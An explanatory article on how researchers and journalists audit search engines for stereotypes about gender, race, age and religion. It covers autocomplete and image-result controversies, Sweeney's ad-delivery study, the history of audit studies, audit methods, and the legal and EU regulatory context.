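# Auditing search engines for stereotypes about gender, age and religion

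## What does it mean to say that a search engine stereotypes people?

Search engines respond to queries with suggestions, pictures and links, and these queries often name a group of people, such as women, Muslims or old people. Since the early 2010s, researchers, journalists and campaigners have sent planned queries about such groups to Google and its rivals and looked for stereotypes in the results. Researchers call this an algorithm audit, a systematic test of an algorithmic system, usually from outside, in which the tester varies the inputs and records the outputs.

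In one of the best-known examples, from 9 March 2013, Google's search box offered to complete "women should" with "stay at home", "be slaves" and "be in the kitchen". Its suggestions for "women need to" included "be controlled" and "be disciplined". The advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai placed suggestions like these over women's mouths in a series of portraits. UN Women (2013), the United Nations body for gender equality, presented the ads as proof of how widespread sexism is. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble (2018), a scholar of search engines and race, lists the suggestions and objects to that reading. She argues that the campaign treated search as a mirror of its users, put all the blame on them and excused the company that selects and displays the suggestions. Which view is right depends partly on how the suggestions are produced.

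### Where suggestions, images and links come from

An autocomplete suggestion is a query that a search engine proposes while the user is still typing. Google draws most of them from earlier searches. According to a Google post of October 2020, its software looks up common and fast-rising queries that match the typed words, such as "best star trek series" for "best star trek". It then adjusts the list for language and place, so people who type "driving test" in California and in Ontario see different towns, and those in Ontario see the Canadian spelling "centre". The user's own past searches also affect the suggestions, according to Google's current help page. The matching can be literal. When a reporter for the trade magazine Adweek repeated the "women should" query, the first suggestion was "women shoulder bags".

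Google's account of its suggestions gives several reasons not to read the list as an opinion poll. The company says that it does not simply show the most common queries on a topic. For long queries, the software may predict only the next few words, and it uses word patterns from across the web as well as real searches, so a suggestion may be a sentence that nobody has typed in full. Searching for a statement also doesn't mean agreeing with it. Someone who searches for "women should be in combat" may support the idea, oppose it or be researching an essay.

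The opening words of a query also affect the suggestions. One reader of an article about the UN Women ads by the citizen-media network Global Voices commented that a phrase about what women should do will naturally bring up people laying down rules for women, and that "women can" brought up "women can vote" and "women can have it all". This is a fair objection to treating the ads as evidence of what most people think, but a weaker one to an audit that uses the same words for several groups. Auditors use a query template, which is a fixed phrase with a slot for a social group, such as "why are [group]". Even then, some difference is to be expected. Google gives the example that "trip to New York" may bring up "for Christmas" while "trip to San Francisco" brings up "and Yosemite", because people want different things from the two cities.

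Google then moderates the selected suggestions, removing or blocking those that break its rules. Automated filters try to catch suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and staff remove offending ones that the filters miss, along with close variants. The rules apply only to suggestions, so anyone can still type the full query and get results. An auditor therefore records suggestions that reflect past searches, minus those Google has hidden, and cannot tell from the recording alone how much Google hid. Suggestions may also be becoming less closely tied to past searches. ITPro's *Google adds AI to the search box* quotes Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, on a May 2026 redesign that offers "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete".

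Image results depend heavily on text. According to Google's guidance for website owners, Google works out what a picture shows from the page around it, including captions and image titles, and from the alt text, a description that site owners write for people who cannot see the image. The file name adds a slight clue. Google combines all this with computer vision, software that recognises what is in a picture. User behaviour probably affects the results too, since Google says it judges relevance partly from aggregated, anonymised data on how people interact with results, though it says this about Search as a whole, not images in particular.

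Relying on text can produce odd effects. South China Morning Post's *Do Google's 'unprofessional hair' results show it is racist?* recounts how a business student searched Google Images for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" in April 2016 and got mainly black women with natural hair, while "professional" hairstyles brought up coiffed white women. The NZ Herald reported that many of the pictures in the first set came from articles and blog posts that discussed prejudice against black women's hair. The writers had put the word "unprofessional" next to the photographs to dispute it, but software that pairs words with nearby pictures can easily miss this. The student still saw a page on which black women's hair illustrated "unprofessional".

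Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* groups the factors that determine the order of ordinary web results into five categories. The first is the meaning of the query. For example, the system treats "change laptop brightness" and "adjust laptop brightness" as the same request. The second is relevance, which depends on interaction data and on whether the page contains the query's words, especially in headings and body text. The third is quality, which Google estimates by checking, among other things, whether prominent websites link to the page. The fourth is how easy the page is to use, which matters when pages are otherwise about equal. The fifth is context, such as location, search history and settings, so a search for "football" leads to the Chicago Bears in Chicago and to the Premier League in London. The weight of each factor changes with the kind of query.

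None of these factors is about gender, age or religion, and Google says that its systems are not designed to infer a user's race, religion or politics. A ranking can still be lopsided, because the pages, links and clicks all come from people, some of whom have money at stake. Noble told the University of Illinois News Bureau that search engines retrieve popular sites, but also sites whose owners have used money and technical skill to reach the first page. Google says that nobody can pay it for a better ranking and that it labels advertisements, which is a reply to a slightly different charge. Noble and Google can both be right, since a site owner can pay a specialist to tune a page without paying Google. Popularity alone is therefore a poor explanation of what appears at the top, and to that extent Noble's objection to the mirror comparison holds. The comparison is still partly right for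 search suggestions, which are based mainly on earlier searches.

### Stereotypes and representational harm

To say that a search engine stereotypes people is shorthand for a claim about its output, since the engine itself has no beliefs. A stereotype is a generalisation that ties a trait to the members of a social group. The trait may be flattering, as in the idea that Asian Americans are good at mathematics, and the generalisation may have some statistical basis. For example, most nurses in most countries are women. Whether a page of images showing only female nurses counts as skewed depends on the baseline it is compared with, which might be an equal split or the actual share of women in the job.

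A search suggestion such as "Women cannot drive" states a stereotype by itself, so seeing it once is enough to establish that Google displayed it. In image results, a stereotype appears only across the whole set, because one photograph of a female nurse shows only that one nurse is a woman. An auditor therefore has to count how many of the nurses pictured are women.

Scholars call this representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is portrayed. They distinguish it from the unequal allocation of goods, as when a bank refuses a woman a loan it would have given to a man with the same finances. The refusal has an identifiable victim, and an investigator can record whether it happened. When Google suggested that women should be in the kitchen, no particular woman was denied anything at that moment. The injury, if there was one, was to the standing of women in general, and somebody has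 to judge whether a given phrase or picture causes it. Representational harm is therefore harder to measure and easier to dismiss.

Noble argues that bad portrayals should be taken seriously because groups differ in power. In her view, a bad portrayal does little harm to people in powerful groups because others mostly treat them as individuals. Members of marginalised groups are less likely to be treated that way, so the image of the group affects how each of them is seen. The two kinds of harm may also be connected, if search results shape an employer's idea of who looks like an engineer and the employer hires accordingly. An audit of search results cannot establish that causal link, because it records what the engine displayed and not what anyone did afterwards.

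### Four things an audit may find

"Biased results" can mean several different things. It helps to keep four of them apart, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

A search engine can stereotype people by leaving a group out of its results. In September 2015, Noble searched Google Images for "professor style" while logged in to her own account, and remarked that the results left out professors who looked like her, a black woman. Each picture on such a page may be unobjectionable on its own, so to show that a group is missing, an auditor needs to count the people pictured and compare the count with a baseline.

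A search engine may present a group in a demeaning way, with phrases such as "women should be slaves" or "women need to be put in their places". The content itself is the evidence, but it is difficult to get several readers to agree on where rudeness or oddity becomes contempt. Moderation can't supply missing content, so it works best on this kind of finding, where a company can delete the insulting phrase.

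A search engine can attach a trait to a group without insulting it. The Conversation's *Google's algorithms discriminate against women and people of colour* describes the adjectives that Google offered for narrowing down an image search. Those for "women" included "attractive", "skinny" and "pregnant", while the first three for "men" were "cartoon", "hair style" and "old". Each word is harmless by itself, and an auditor who had looked only at women would have had little to report without the comparison with men. The article reads the adjectives as a sign that society values women for their beauty and men for their wisdom, but "cartoon" and "hair style" are weak evidence for that conclusion.

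Finally, a search engine may sexualise a group. In 2011 Noble was looking for things that might interest her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. She typed "black girls" into Google and got a page full of pornography, though nothing in her query was sexual. Auditors test whether a neutral name for a group returns sexual material, and whether this happens more for some groups than for others. Sexualised results are often demeaning too, but they are worth counting separately, partly because the commercial forces behind them are different (pornographic sites compete hard for the first page) and partly because search engines have dedicated filters for explicit material.

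One page of results can stereotype people in more than one way. A search for a profession might leave out older women and show younger women in revealing clothes, and a single "bias score" would not distinguish between the two problems.

### Why the testing happens from outside

Google publishes the general factors in its ranking but not the formula. Noble stresses that the platforms she studied are proprietary, so the public could not intervene in them even if it knew how to program. Details occasionally leak. Search Engine Land's *Unpacking Google's massive search documentation leak* describes internal documents with more than 14,000 potential ranking features. An outsider still could not use that list to predict what a given query will return, which also depends on the pages that exist that day and on how people have been clicking.

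Anyone with a browser can see a search engine's outputs. Noble compares this to broadcasting, where people can criticise a sexist television show without knowing how to build a cathode ray tube. The comparison holds except that everyone who tunes in to a broadcast sees the same programme, whereas two people who type the same query may see different pages. This difference causes most of the technical problems in auditing search engines.

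Reporters who tried to repeat the UN Women searches got only some of the same suggestions. The Adweek reporter's list for "women should" contained shoulder bags, shoulder exercises and two suggestions in favour of women in combat, though other phrases from the campaign gave results much like those in the ads. HuffPost reproduced several of the suggestions but not all. Global Voices' *Women should be submissive and other Google autocomplete suggestions* (2013) collected searches in 12 languages from contributors around the world between 19 and 25 October 2013. The results varied a good deal. Suggestions included that women cannot "donate blood" in Peru, cannot "live without marriage" in Egypt and should "be seen and not heard" in Britain. Hostile suggestions were therefore not limited to English, but these searches cannot explain why countries differed, because the contributors used similar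 but not identical phrases, and language, place and user all changed together.

The date of an audit matters as much as the place. Google says that it runs hundreds of thousands of experiments on its search engine every year, and it can also react to bad publicity within days. In August 2026 people noticed that its AI Overviews, the software-generated answers above the links, responded to "I'm alone with an African" with advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if in danger. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Hajdari (2026) reported in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that by 26 August the same kind of prompt no longer produced the same kind of answer, so an audit begun a week late would have found little to record.

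The user is the third source of variation, though the size of its effect is hard to predict. Noble expected the many Black feminist texts in her search history to change the results for "black girls", but they did not. There is also noise, meaning differences that appear even when the same query is sent under the same conditions. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search technology, reports that he got a hostile answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", while other people reported hostile answers for other religions. He suspects that these differences came from location, time and user, and possibly from chance in how the software composes its text.

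A screenshot is good evidence that a result appeared once, to one person. To claim that a search engine treats one group worse than another, an auditor has to repeat the queries, keep the place and time the same, and change only the name of the group. Mitra's swap of "muslim" for "christian" is a small version of that design. Social scientists had long used it in audit studies, which are field experiments in which researchers send landlords or employers matched applicants who differ in a single trait.

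## How did tests for human discrimination become a method for testing algorithms?

In the early 1970s, pairs of observers visited 25 apartment houses in the United States that had advertised flats to rent. All the pairs posed as couples looking for a home and told the same story about themselves, but some were white and others belonged to an ethnic minority. White couples were told that a flat was available 80% of the time and minority couples less than half the time, as Urman, Smirnov and Lasser recount in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2024). A minority couple who were told that nothing was available could not have known whether this was true, because seeing the pattern required both sets of answers.

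### What the coin toss buys

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) trace the audit study to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. The method is distinct from financial auditing. Researchers later used it to test employers, mortgage lenders and car dealers.

Two testers sent in person never differ in race alone. One may be friendlier or better dressed, and testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that bring it about. Researchers therefore also run the test on paper, with invented applicants. The handbook *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives as its classic example a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under white-sounding names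 and some under Black-sounding ones, and counted the invitations to interview. Applications under white-sounding names brought 50% more invitations than the same number under Black-sounding names. The gap was about the same in all the industries they tested.

In a résumé test, researchers assign names to applications at random, so strong résumés and generous employers are split about equally between Black-sounding and white-sounding names. If the gap in callbacks is too large to be luck, the names caused it. The researchers don't have to know how employers think or list everything else that might influence them. Comparing real applicants would have proved much less, because Black and white jobseekers may differ in schooling, experience or the firms they apply to, and an employer could attribute the gap to any of these.

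Random assignment also keeps the arithmetic simple. Sandvig and colleagues note that audit studies often serve as evidence in lawsuits, so researchers use coin tosses and percentages that a judge can follow.

The method is limited to jobs that employers advertise. Assigning names by coin toss also lets researchers show that the name made the difference, but not which of its associations did. In the United States, distinctively Black names are associated with poorer families as well as with race, so an employer may be reacting partly to class.

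### An airline's booking screen

In 2014 Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort proposed using a similar approach to detect discrimination by software. Their opening example was SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the country were using it to book seats on most airlines. American's staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best one. A group inside the company picked sorting rules that favoured American's own flights, a practice employees called "screen science".

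Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives, and the government opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was the competitive reason for creating the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, required the operators of every reservation system to tell anyone who asked which criteria the system used to rank flights and how much weight each one had.

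Like a search engine, SABRE gave users a ranked list, users trusted the top results, and its owner had interests of its own. But Crandall's bias was deliberate, and he admitted it. Sandvig and colleagues wanted a method that would also detect harmful patterns that were unintended and legal. They describe the "reply girls" of 2012, women who posted YouTube videos with their cleavage in the preview picture and labelled them as responses to popular videos on current topics. This presumably made YouTube's software more likely to recommend the videos to people who had been watching the news. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had studied the extent of this. Any one such recommendation could have had many causes, so it would take systematic testing to find out whether the pattern was widespread.

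### Five ways to audit an algorithm

In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and examine it, as in the remedy of 1984. This disturbs nobody, and the company may not know what the researchers are looking for. Sandvig and colleagues still thought it unlikely to work. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them would help spammers. Even the discussion site Reddit, which made its code public, withheld the part that protects its voting from abuse. A trusted body could examine the code in confidence, which would keep it from spammers. The harder problem is that a ranking program is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to treat a race worse. Discrimination may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and to find out, people fed it data and looked at the results,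 which is a different kind of audit.

Researchers can also audit a platform by questioning its users. In a noninvasive user audit, people describe what they searched for and what they saw, or agree to share their searches and results. The company has little to object to, since everyone is using the service normally. But if women report worse results than men, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may have been searching for different things. Memory and embarrassment also distort the answers. In other surveys, people's reports of their own behaviour differed from measurements of it by as much as 50%. A browser add-on that saves each page would solve the memory problem, but many people would still refuse to share searches about their health or money.

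A scraping audit uses a script instead of users to send repeated queries and store the results. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 categories. The method suits anything a website shows to the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers it useful for "comparing results for different groups or terms", which is what most stereotype audits do. However, the script may send queries that no real user would, or send them far more often, so it may miss what a person with a search history would see. Websites' terms of service also commonly forbid scraping.

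The sock puppet audit is the method most like the test with couples in the apartment houses. Programs pose as users, and the researcher decides, at random if need be, which of them will look like women or like poor people. This gives the researcher a great deal of control and makes it possible to study traits that real participants might not want to discuss, such as HIV infection. The drawback is that the method requires deception. The researcher feeds false data into the system, and enough of it could change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure.

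Sandvig and colleagues preferred a crowdsourced audit, in which researchers pay people to do what the sock puppets would do, largely for legal reasons. US law apparently might punish a program for imitating a person but not a person who follows the same instructions, which they thought absurd. A crowdsourced audit may not need any deception, because researchers can pay people in many countries to type the same query and save the results, so no one has to fake a location. It costs more than a script, and testers who pretend to be someone else still give the search engine false data, as sock puppets do. In 2013, Global Voices used volunteers for a looser version of this method to collect autocomplete suggestions.

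Most later auditors did not take this advice. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2025), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that 87 used scraping without simulating a particular user. Another 48 used scraping and simulated a user, which roughly corresponds to the sock puppet design. Crowdsourcing was the third most common method, with 32 audits, and only one study audited the code of open-source news apps.

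### One target and no random assignment

Sandvig and colleagues admitted that they were stretching the word "audit". The housing researchers of the 1970s wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords and weren't investigating any particular one, whereas an audit of a search engine usually targets one company. When Sandvig and colleagues were writing, Google handled up to 98% of searches in some countries, so they called it silly to present a test of Google as a survey of search engines in general. They compared such audits to investigative journalism or a prosecution, and expected organised opposition from the companies.

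Findings about a single company's software can also go out of date faster than findings about thousands of landlords, who do not all change their habits on the same day. The company can change its software for everybody at once, as Google apparently did with its AI Overviews in August 2026.

A typical scraping audit also breaks with the tradition by not assigning anything at random. The researcher sends "why are women" and "why are men" to the same search engine and compares the suggestions. Sandvig and colleagues consider the lack of randomisation a real weakness for establishing causes, and it means that most audits of stereotypes are not experiments in the older sense. Metaxa and colleagues define an audit as a randomised controlled experiment outside the laboratory, but the study that opens their own handbook is hard to fit into that definition.

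That study began in 2012, when the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name to find one of her papers. An advertisement at the top of the page read "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?". She had no arrest record, and the information she bought from the advertiser listed no arrests. A search for a colleague's name brought up an advertisement from the same company that did not mention arrests. Sweeney then collected the advertisements shown for more than 2,000 real people's names, some likely to belong to Black people and others to white people. Advertisements suggesting an arrest were up to 25% more likely to appear for the Black names, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

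Sweeney compared matched queries, and matching provides much of the benefit of random assignment. Résumé researchers need random assignment because employers differ from one another. An auditor of a search engine can send both versions of a query to the same system, from the same computer, within seconds. If the results keep differing in the same way over many repetitions, the change of wording is the only plausible cause. The auditor can also send the queries in random order, so that a software change partway through does not affect one group more than the other. The comparison is then a proper experiment, though only on one company's system.

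Two matched résumés deserve the same reply because researchers wrote them to be equally good. Researchers cannot, however, make the search terms "women" and "men" equivalent in this way, because people have searched for them for different purposes for years and the web pages that contain them differ. Some of the differences are trivial. "Christian", for instance, is also a man's first name, so a search for it may bring up an actor, while a search for "Muslim" brings up believers. An auditor who finds a difference has shown that the results depend on the name of the group, but not that they should have been the same.

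An audit also doesn't reveal the cause inside the system. Metaxa and colleagues offer two explanations for Sweeney's result, and her figures fit both. Advertisers may have deliberately aimed the arrest wording at Black-sounding names. Or they may have given Google several versions of the text, and its software may have learned that people who searched for those names clicked more often on the one about arrests. The harm to the person whose name appears beside the word "Arrested?" is the same either way, but anyone who wanted to stop it would need to know whether the advertisers or the software caused it.

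### From a proposal to a literature

Researchers, including Sweeney, were auditing search engines before the 2014 paper gave this work a shared vocabulary. In 2013, Noble published her findings on searches for "black girls", and the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts published a study of the questions about social groups that Google's autocomplete suggested.

The 2021 handbook by Metaxa and colleagues added rules for auditing. Its seven authors, who include Sandvig and Karahalios, had carried out more than 35 audits between them. They divide the design of an audit into nine decisions, from legal and ethical questions to timing, personalisation and the reporting of results. They also distinguish audits from other kinds of testing. A company that shows two versions of a page to different customers is studying the customers, whereas an auditor studies the system. Software engineers run tests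 that each pass or fail, but an auditor must combine many queries to get a result. Audits are also done from outside, with or without the company's consent. As a consequence, Metaxa and colleagues acknowledge, auditors usually measure only what a system puts out and rely on theory for its effects on the people who see it.

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 for his review of algorithm audits. He defined an audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour, which requires neither an experiment nor matched inputs. He sorted the studies by the problem they addressed. Twenty-nine examined "distortion", where software misrepresents an underlying reality, for instance by favouring one political side. Another 21 examined "discrimination", which included reinforcing harmful stereotypes. The remaining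 12 examined the misuse of people's data or content, or errors of classification.

Twenty-five of the 62 audits examined search, but that count overstates how much was known about stereotypes. Only five of the 25 were mainly about discrimination, and three of those tested searches on job and freelance sites such as LinkedIn and TaskRabbit. The other two were Noble's study and one by Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) of gender in Google's image results for occupations. Bandy's list of discrimination audits omits Baker and Potts, perhaps because their linguistics paper did not use the terms he searched for. He suspected that his database search had missed many studies from before 2016. The true number of studies of stereotypes in search was therefore higher, though probably still small.

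Bandy also added a design he called the carrier puppet to Sandvig's list. It resembles a sock puppet, except that its actions affect real users. For example, a researcher might buy job advertisements on Facebook to see whether the software shows them to fewer women than men. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak renamed this design "repurposing" because researchers use a platform's ordinary functions for a test, without any puppets.

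Their own review covers 176 audits published up to the end of 2024. The number of papers grew from fewer than five a year before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Search remained the most common subject, with 78 audits. Google Search featured in 67 audits, Bing in 16 and Baidu, the Chinese search engine, in four. Only 46 of the 176 looked at how a system treats or portrays different groups of people. The table lists the most common groups, countries and languages; an audit may count in several rows.

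| Group attribute | Audits | Country | Audits | Language | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38 | United States | 100 | English | 132 |
| Age | 17 | Germany | 24 | German | 15 |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 |
| Socio-economic background | 5 | France | 8 | French | 7 |
| Nationality | 4 | Russia | 7 | Chinese, Italian, Spanish | 5 each |
| Religion | 3 | Italy, Spain | 6 each | Dutch, Portuguese | 4 each |
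| Sexuality | 3 | Brazil | 5 | Arabic | 3 |

Gender was the most studied trait, and 32 of the 38 gender audits considered only men and women. Twelve studied no other trait. Every audit that included age also included gender, so researchers have mostly learned about age as a by-product. Almost no audits covered religion. These numbers include audits of social media, advertising and shopping sites as well as search engines, so an even smaller share concerns any one trait in search results.

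The language gap matters more for stereotypes than for some other subjects, because the software chooses from pages and past searches that differ between languages. A finding about "women should" in English is therefore weak evidence about the equivalent phrase in Hindi, whereas a finding about how Google uses a person's location might hold anywhere if the software is the same everywhere. None of the 176 audits examined Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

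The review's coverage is limited because it searched an academic database in English. The reviewers looked for audits in Mandarin and five European languages besides English and found no empirical ones, so the imbalance is probably real. The count excludes journalists' investigations and campaigners' collections, which include some of the best-known examples of stereotyped search results.

### Deception, contracts and the law

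The old audit studies broke a basic rule of research ethics. Landlords and employers did not consent, and the researchers lied to them, wasted their time and often never told them afterwards that they had been studied. Sandvig and colleagues explain that scholars accepted this because discrimination is an important problem that is hard to detect in any other way. Under the Belmont Report, the founding document of American research ethics, researchers are to weigh such benefits against the risks.

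The excuse does not apply to trivial questions. In 2001 a professor at Columbia University's business school studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

By these standards, a scraping audit is mild. It deceives no individual and uses a little of a large company's computing power, whereas a fake résumé takes up a recruiter's time. Sandvig concludes that auditing platforms should be less controversial than auditing landlords. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser object that he leaves out the users. A researcher who posts offensive material to test a site's moderation may upset people who see it, and fake posts can stay online permanently. Reading search results leaves far fewer traces. Still, Google bases its suggestions largely on past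 searches, so an auditor who submitted enough hostile queries about a group could in principle add to the pattern they were studying.

American law long treated the milder practice more harshly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service lacked authorisation. One of the four researchers who wrote the 2014 paper received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. In June 2016 Sandvig, Karahalios, the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, and a journalism organisation sued the government, arguing among other things that the statute violated their freedom of speech.

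By the end, only Wilson and Mislove's claim was left. They planned to post profiles of invented jobseekers, along with invented vacancies, on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether gender or race affected how the software ranked candidates. Each profile would state that the person was not real. In March 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The judge distinguished public parts of the internet from those behind a barrier such as a password, and held that a list of terms is not such a barrier. Terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give poor warning of a criminal penalty. Treating violations as crimes, he added, "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the planned research was legal, he dismissed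 the case as moot and did not rule on the question of free speech.

The *Sandvig* ruling gave researchers less protection than they had hoped for. The law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) notes that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. The judge also said that breaking a site's terms may still have consequences in civil law, and he did not decide what happens once a company has sent a researcher a letter demanding that the scraping stop. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the same statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search, but it did not decide whether written terms can limit access. A stereotype audit that uses ordinary search results without logging in relies on what *Sandvig* treated as public information, and its main legal risk is a civil claim.

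Companies have little reason to relax their terms. TikTok allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but had banned it by the end of 2022. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser describe a representative of a large platform who was interested in a study based on scraped data and did not object to such research, but said the ban had to stay because of commercial competitors. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch gave up a study of Instagram under threat of legal action from the company. Even a researcher who would win in court may be unable to afford the case, and those on short contracts or visas have the most to lose. Sandvig has therefore called for a "right to audit" that terms of service could not override.

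Urman, Smirnov and Lasser think this unequal risk helps explain why audits concentrate on Western platforms and English, since secure posts at prestigious Western universities give the best protection. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because researchers at Swiss institutions contributed to 15 of the 176 audits in the larger review, and none of those audits was about Switzerland.

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 puts special duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have included Google Search and Bing since 2023. They must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must also pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance every year. This audit is similar to a financial audit, and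 the organisation doesn't have to send the search engine any test queries about women or Muslims.

Article 40 of the Act matters more for outside researchers, because it requires these companies to give researchers who meet certain conditions access to data that are already public on their services, and to give "vetted" researchers access to internal data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published detailed rules for the internal data on 2 July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*), and they took effect on 29 October 2025 (*New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researchers and passes on their requests. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025),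 so somebody studying autocomplete would have to argue that demeaning suggestions are such a risk.

Internal data could reveal things that test queries cannot, such as how many suggestions about a group Google has removed under its own rules. But a company that supplies the data has an interest in the outcome. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) lists conflicts of interest among the obstacles to Article 40, and calls for clear vetting procedures and standard formats for sharing data. Researchers can still use test queries from outside to check the data a company provides, and those whom no regulator has vetted have no other method.

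## What did the first studies of autocomplete find?

Noble's work on search engines began in 2009, when a friend, André Brock of the University of Michigan, told her she should see what happened when she googled "black girls". The page of pornography stunned her, but she thought it was an aberration that might go away. It was still there in 2011, when she searched on her stepdaughter's behalf, and on 18 September that year she saved a dated screenshot of the first page of results.

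She wrote about the results in *Bitch*, a feminist magazine, in spring 2012. On 15 April, Noble (2012) added in *Missed Connections* that Google had changed its algorithm and that pornography no longer dominated a search for black girls. She linked the change to her article, which is plausible given the timing, but she couldn't check. In The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, though, she reported that the first result was now blackgirlsareeasy.com, which wasn't a pornographic site but relied on the same stereotypes. Years later The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, found the link to pornography again in Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to advertisers. The tool offered no suggestions for "White girls" or "White boys". Google said it had removed the terms.

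Noble's work is strongest on what the results meant, because she placed her screenshot in the long history of sexualised images of Black women in American media. She also told readers that searching for "Latinas" and "Asian women" would bring up plenty of pornography. But a list of bad pages gives little idea of how much worse these groups fare than others. Measuring that requires running the same search on several groups, which Noble did on a small scale. On 25 January 2013 she saved Google's suggestions for "why are black women so" and "why are white women so", in effect using one query template for two groups.

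### Sweeney's 2,184 names

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) is about advertisements rather than autocomplete, but it is a good example of how to turn an alarming search into a test. After seeing the arrest advertisement for her own name, Sweeney spent hours trying more names with her colleague Adam Tanner, who concluded that the arrest wording went with black-sounding names. Sweeney didn't believe him, but nothing she tried refuted him, so she designed a proper study to test his conclusion.

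She needed names that signalled race. Most of her 63 first names came from two earlier studies, which had used birth records to find names far more common among black babies or among white ones. She also needed last names, because Google's explanation of the advertisements showed that they matched an exact first and last name. She collected 2,184 full names of real people from PeekYou, a site that compiles online profiles, and from Google searches such as "Ebony PhD". Where she found a photograph, she noted the person's apparent race. Among the people pictured, 88% of those with black-identifying first names looked black, and 96% of those with white-identifying first names looked white.

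In September and October 2012 she searched for each name once on Google and once on the Reuters news website, which carried Google's advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data before every search. Several companies advertised background checks, but only one, Instant Checkmate, used the word "arrest". The table shows how often its advertisements suggested an arrest or a criminal record.

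| Website | First names typical of | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black people | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White people | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black people | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White people | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Her headline figure of 25% comes from Reuters and is the relative difference between 60% and 48%, a gap of 12 percentage points. It covers only the wording of the advertisements. Google also showed many more of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names (366 for 835 names) than for white-identifying names (66 for 1,349).

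The pattern had exceptions. "Dustin", a mostly white name, brought up arrest wording 81% of the time on Reuters and every time on Google, while "Imani", a mostly black name, usually got neutral text on Reuters. Differences in arrest rates don't explain the pattern well, since the wording did not depend on the company's records. Searches for Jill Foley, Jill Schneider and Jill James brought up neutral advertisements even though the company had arrest records under all three names.

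Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same advertisement texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If so, users' clicks are a more likely cause than deliberate targeting, but she could not confirm this from outside. She expected the evidence to disappear, and she collected more data from 30 websites before announcing her results. By 25 March 2013, the advertisements no longer appeared on Reuters.

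### 2,690 unfinished questions

Sweeney's study used the names of individuals. The linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts of Lancaster University looked at what Google suggested about whole groups. They typed the beginnings of questions and recorded how the search box completed them. They had noticed odd completions while searching with the words "gay" and "black". Cision's *Don’t be Evil?*, a press release from their publisher, lists the completions of "why do gay": "men have high voices", "men get aids", "men lisp", "people exist" and "talk funny".

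The researchers then combined question words with group names to form openings such as "why are blacks", "do gay people" and "should jews". Baker (2013), in *In the press*, gives the total as 2,690 questions about 12 social groups, an average of about 220 per group. The researchers sorted the questions by the quality each one mentioned, such as appearance, behaviour or sexual attitudes, and compared the groups.

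Questions about Muslims and Jewish people tended to be about how they look or behave, while questions about white people tended to be about their sexual attitudes. Black people, gay people and men attracted the most negative stereotypes. The finding about men fits poorly with the concern expressed in the paper that minorities and historically oppressed groups seem to be stereotyped most, though a group can attract many stereotypes without most of them being negative.

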